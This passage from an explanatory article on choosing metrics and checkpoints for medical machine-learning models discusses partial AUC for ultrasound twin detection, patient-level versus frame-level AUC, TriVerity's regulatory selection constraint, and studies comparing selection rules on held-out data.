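Delahunt and colleagues ran an automatic hyperparameter search twice, guided once by AUC over videos and once by AUC over patients, and kept everything else the same. The best models from the two searches had very similar ROC curves for videos, but the model from the search guided by patient AUC had a much better curve for patients. Across the settings tried, the two AUCs were uncorrelated.

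The lack of correlation is surprising, since the patient's score comes from the video scores. N may be part of the explanation. Changing N changes the AUC over patients but not the AUC over videos, so the AUC over videos can't be used to choose N. A team could partly correct this by choosing N afterwards, using the AUC over patients, but the experiment does not show how much of the difference would remain.

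Delahunt and colleagues still recommend training on objects, such as frames, cells or suspected parasites, and using patients only to choose among the results. They give three reasons:

- Medical datasets often contain few patients but many objects. The ratio here is seven to one, and it can be thousands to one for parasites or abnormal cells. A loss averaged over many objects changes more smoothly during training.
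- Objects are easier to learn. A network can readily recognise a parasite in a small image, while "infected patient" is a harder target.
- A model that identifies objects can show them to a clinician, who can check the result and may trust it more.

### Twins: measuring only the useful part of the ROC curve

The second project used a deep network to distinguish twin from single pregnancies by ultrasound. Twin pregnancies carry more risk, but many clinics have no trained sonographer. In a "blind sweep", the operator moves the probe across the abdomen without having to interpret the images, and the network scores the whole examination. The data came from Zambia and the United States.

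The project required a specificity of at least 90%, so no more than one single pregnancy in ten could trigger a false alarm. The ordinary AUC also covers false alarm rates from 10% to 100%, which this project could not use. Delahunt and colleagues therefore calculated a partial AUC, which they call the "sliver" AUC:

partial AUC = (1/0.1) · ∫ sensitivity(f) df, for f from 0 to 0.1

Here f is the false alarm rate. The result is the average sensitivity over the acceptable part of the curve. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.05.

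Their example compares two ROC curves:

| | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| Total AUC | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Partial AUC, specificity above 90% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Average sensitivity over the rest of the curve | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The last row is calculated from the other two. For the first curve, the acceptable tenth contributes 0.1 × 0.82, or 0.082, to the total of 0.90. Dividing the remaining 0.818 by 0.9 gives an average of 0.91 over the rest of the curve. The second curve has the higher total only because it does better at false alarm rates that the project ruled out. Within the limit, the first curve would find about five more of every 100 twin pregnancies on average.

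Delahunt and colleagues provide code for the partial AUC, but the printed version needs a small correction because it sets one variable to zero and then adds the areas to another.

### Epoch 22 or epoch 39

They trained the network with a balanced cross-entropy loss for 40 epochs, numbered from 0 to 39. After each epoch, they calculated five measures on the validation set. One was the Fisher distance, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the sum of their standard deviations.

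| Measure | Epoch with the best value |
|---|---|
| Validation loss | 22 |
| AUC | About 20, then flat |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 29, then mostly flat |
| Fisher distance | 35 |
| Partial AUC | 39 |

After epoch 22, validation loss got worse while the measures tied to the specificity requirement improved. Plots of the scores suggest why. Twins are very hard to identify before about 80 days of pregnancy. At epoch 22, the network gave these early twins middling scores and many single pregnancies fairly high ones. By epoch 35, it gave the early twins very low scores but separated most of the other pregnancies better.

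Cross-entropy penalises this exchange heavily. Suppose the score of an early twin pregnancy falls from 0.20 to 0.01, adding 3.0 to the loss, while the scores of 20 single pregnancies fall from 0.30 to 0.20, reducing it by 2.7 in total. The loss rises by 0.3, even though the early twin pregnancy still ranks below those 20 single pregnancies and twin pregnancies with a score of 0.25 now rank above them instead of below.

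Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on when women come for a scan. Delahunt and colleagues describe the early twins as a "lost cause", but a clinic that examines many women in the first 11 weeks might prefer the network from epoch 22. All five measures combine early and late pregnancies, so none of them would show the trade-off.

### How far the two experiments can be trusted

Both experiments report results on the same validation data used to choose the checkpoint. If a team picks the checkpoint with the highest partial AUC, it will have the highest partial AUC on those data whether or not it is better for new patients. The score plots give some further support for the later epochs, but they come from the same examinations. A proper test would compare the checkpoints chosen by the two rules, using patients whose data were not used for training or selection.

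Clinical metrics can also be noisier than the loss. With 200 single pregnancies in a validation set, for example, the partial AUC would depend only on how the twins rank against the 20 highest-scoring single pregnancies. The steady rise to epoch 39 makes it less likely that the peak was due to chance. But 39 was the last epoch, so a longer run might have done better.

The figures for twin pregnancies show one of five folds, but Delahunt and colleagues report that the other four were similar. The clotting experiment did not use a deep network. Its lesson about frames and patients probably applies to deep networks too, because many of them also score small pieces of a sample before a rule combines the scores, but the effect may differ in size.

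### A regulatory requirement in model selection

Delahunt and colleagues knew of only one earlier example of this approach, a test for emergency departments called TriVerity. *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Buturovic, Mayhew and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which measures the activity of 29 genes in the blood. It estimates how likely a patient is to have a bacterial infection, to have a viral infection and to need intensive care. According to Delahunt and colleagues, the metric used to optimise the test included a constraint from its regulatory pathway.

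The developers also had to move the test from one laboratory platform to another, so they rejected models whose predictions for the same samples had a correlation below 0.92 between the two platforms. Among neural networks, this filter raised the correlation for bacterial infection from 0.891 to 0.942 and barely changed the validation AUC, which fell from 0.834 to 0.832. It made hardly any difference to logistic regression, which they chose for the final product.

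The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TriVerity on 10 January 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). epocrates' *FDA clears first in-class test for rapid sepsis diagnosis* (2025) reports that the decision was based on a study of 1,222 patients at 22 sites. Because that study tested the finished product, it cannot show how much the selection rule contributed.

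### Selection rules tested on separate data

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, ran the kind of comparison that the twin experiment lacked, although not on medical images. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two collections of everyday photographs. They chose checkpoints on validation data and measured the result on test data. For each choice, they calculated how far the checkpoint fell short of the best one in the whole run:

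gap = (best test score − chosen checkpoint's test score) / best test score

They compared two procedures. In the first, they chose a checkpoint after training had run to the end. In the second, early stopping, they ended training once the validation measure had gone 20 epochs without improving. The table gives the gap, in percent, that 95% of results stayed within for networks trained on cross-entropy. F1 is averaged over all classes.

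| Data and target metric | Full training, chosen by cross-entropy | Full training, chosen by target metric | Early stopping, cross-entropy | Early stopping, target metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, accuracy | 12.5 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Tables, F1 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| Photographs, accuracy | 18.3 | 1.8 | 18.3 | 3.0 |
| Photographs, F1 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 2.1 |

After full training, the target metric gave the smaller gap in every row, by a very large margin on photographs. This supports the procedure in the twin experiment, which also trained for all 40 epochs before comparing checkpoints.

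Early stopping reversed the result on the tabular data. A likely reason is that metrics based on counting change in steps. The smallest dataset had 1,000 records, with about 135 used for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. It could easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network was still learning, and training would then stop too soon. A team can avoid this by running the full training schedule and saving the checkpoints, though this takes more computing time.

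Apicella and colleagues also chose checkpoints by C-Loss, a smooth loss that limits the penalty for any one mistake. On the photographs, this left gaps of 1.6% for accuracy and 1.4% for F1 with either procedure, slightly better than choosing by the target metric. The result fits the explanation for the twins, in which a few confident mistakes dominated cross-entropy. But on tabular accuracy after full training, C-Loss did worse than cross-entropy, with a gap of 19.3%, so it can't safely replace cross-entropy everywhere.

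A test on medical data gave less encouraging results. Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, used Dutch general practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer. They tuned the hyperparameters of four tree-based methods with 15 different metrics and tested the models on a held-out quarter of the patients. Models tuned on a given metric, such as AUC, often did not get the best test score on that metric. For gradient boosting machines, one of the four methods, tuning on ordinary cross-entropy gave good AUC and calibration.

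The choice of tuning metric affected individual patients more than the average results show. Among gradient boosting models for colorectal cancer, one patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5% to 51% depending on the metric. Pairs of models usually put more than 70% of patients on the same side of the treatment threshold, but at 70% agreement, two models would classify about 13,000 of the 43,342 patients in the lung cancer test differently.

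Vereijken and colleagues advise against tuning on sensitivity alone, because a model can score well by flagging too many people. They suggest adding a limit, such as a minimum precision. The twin project's metric, sensitivity at 90% specificity, already includes such a limit, since a model cannot raise it by flagging everyone.
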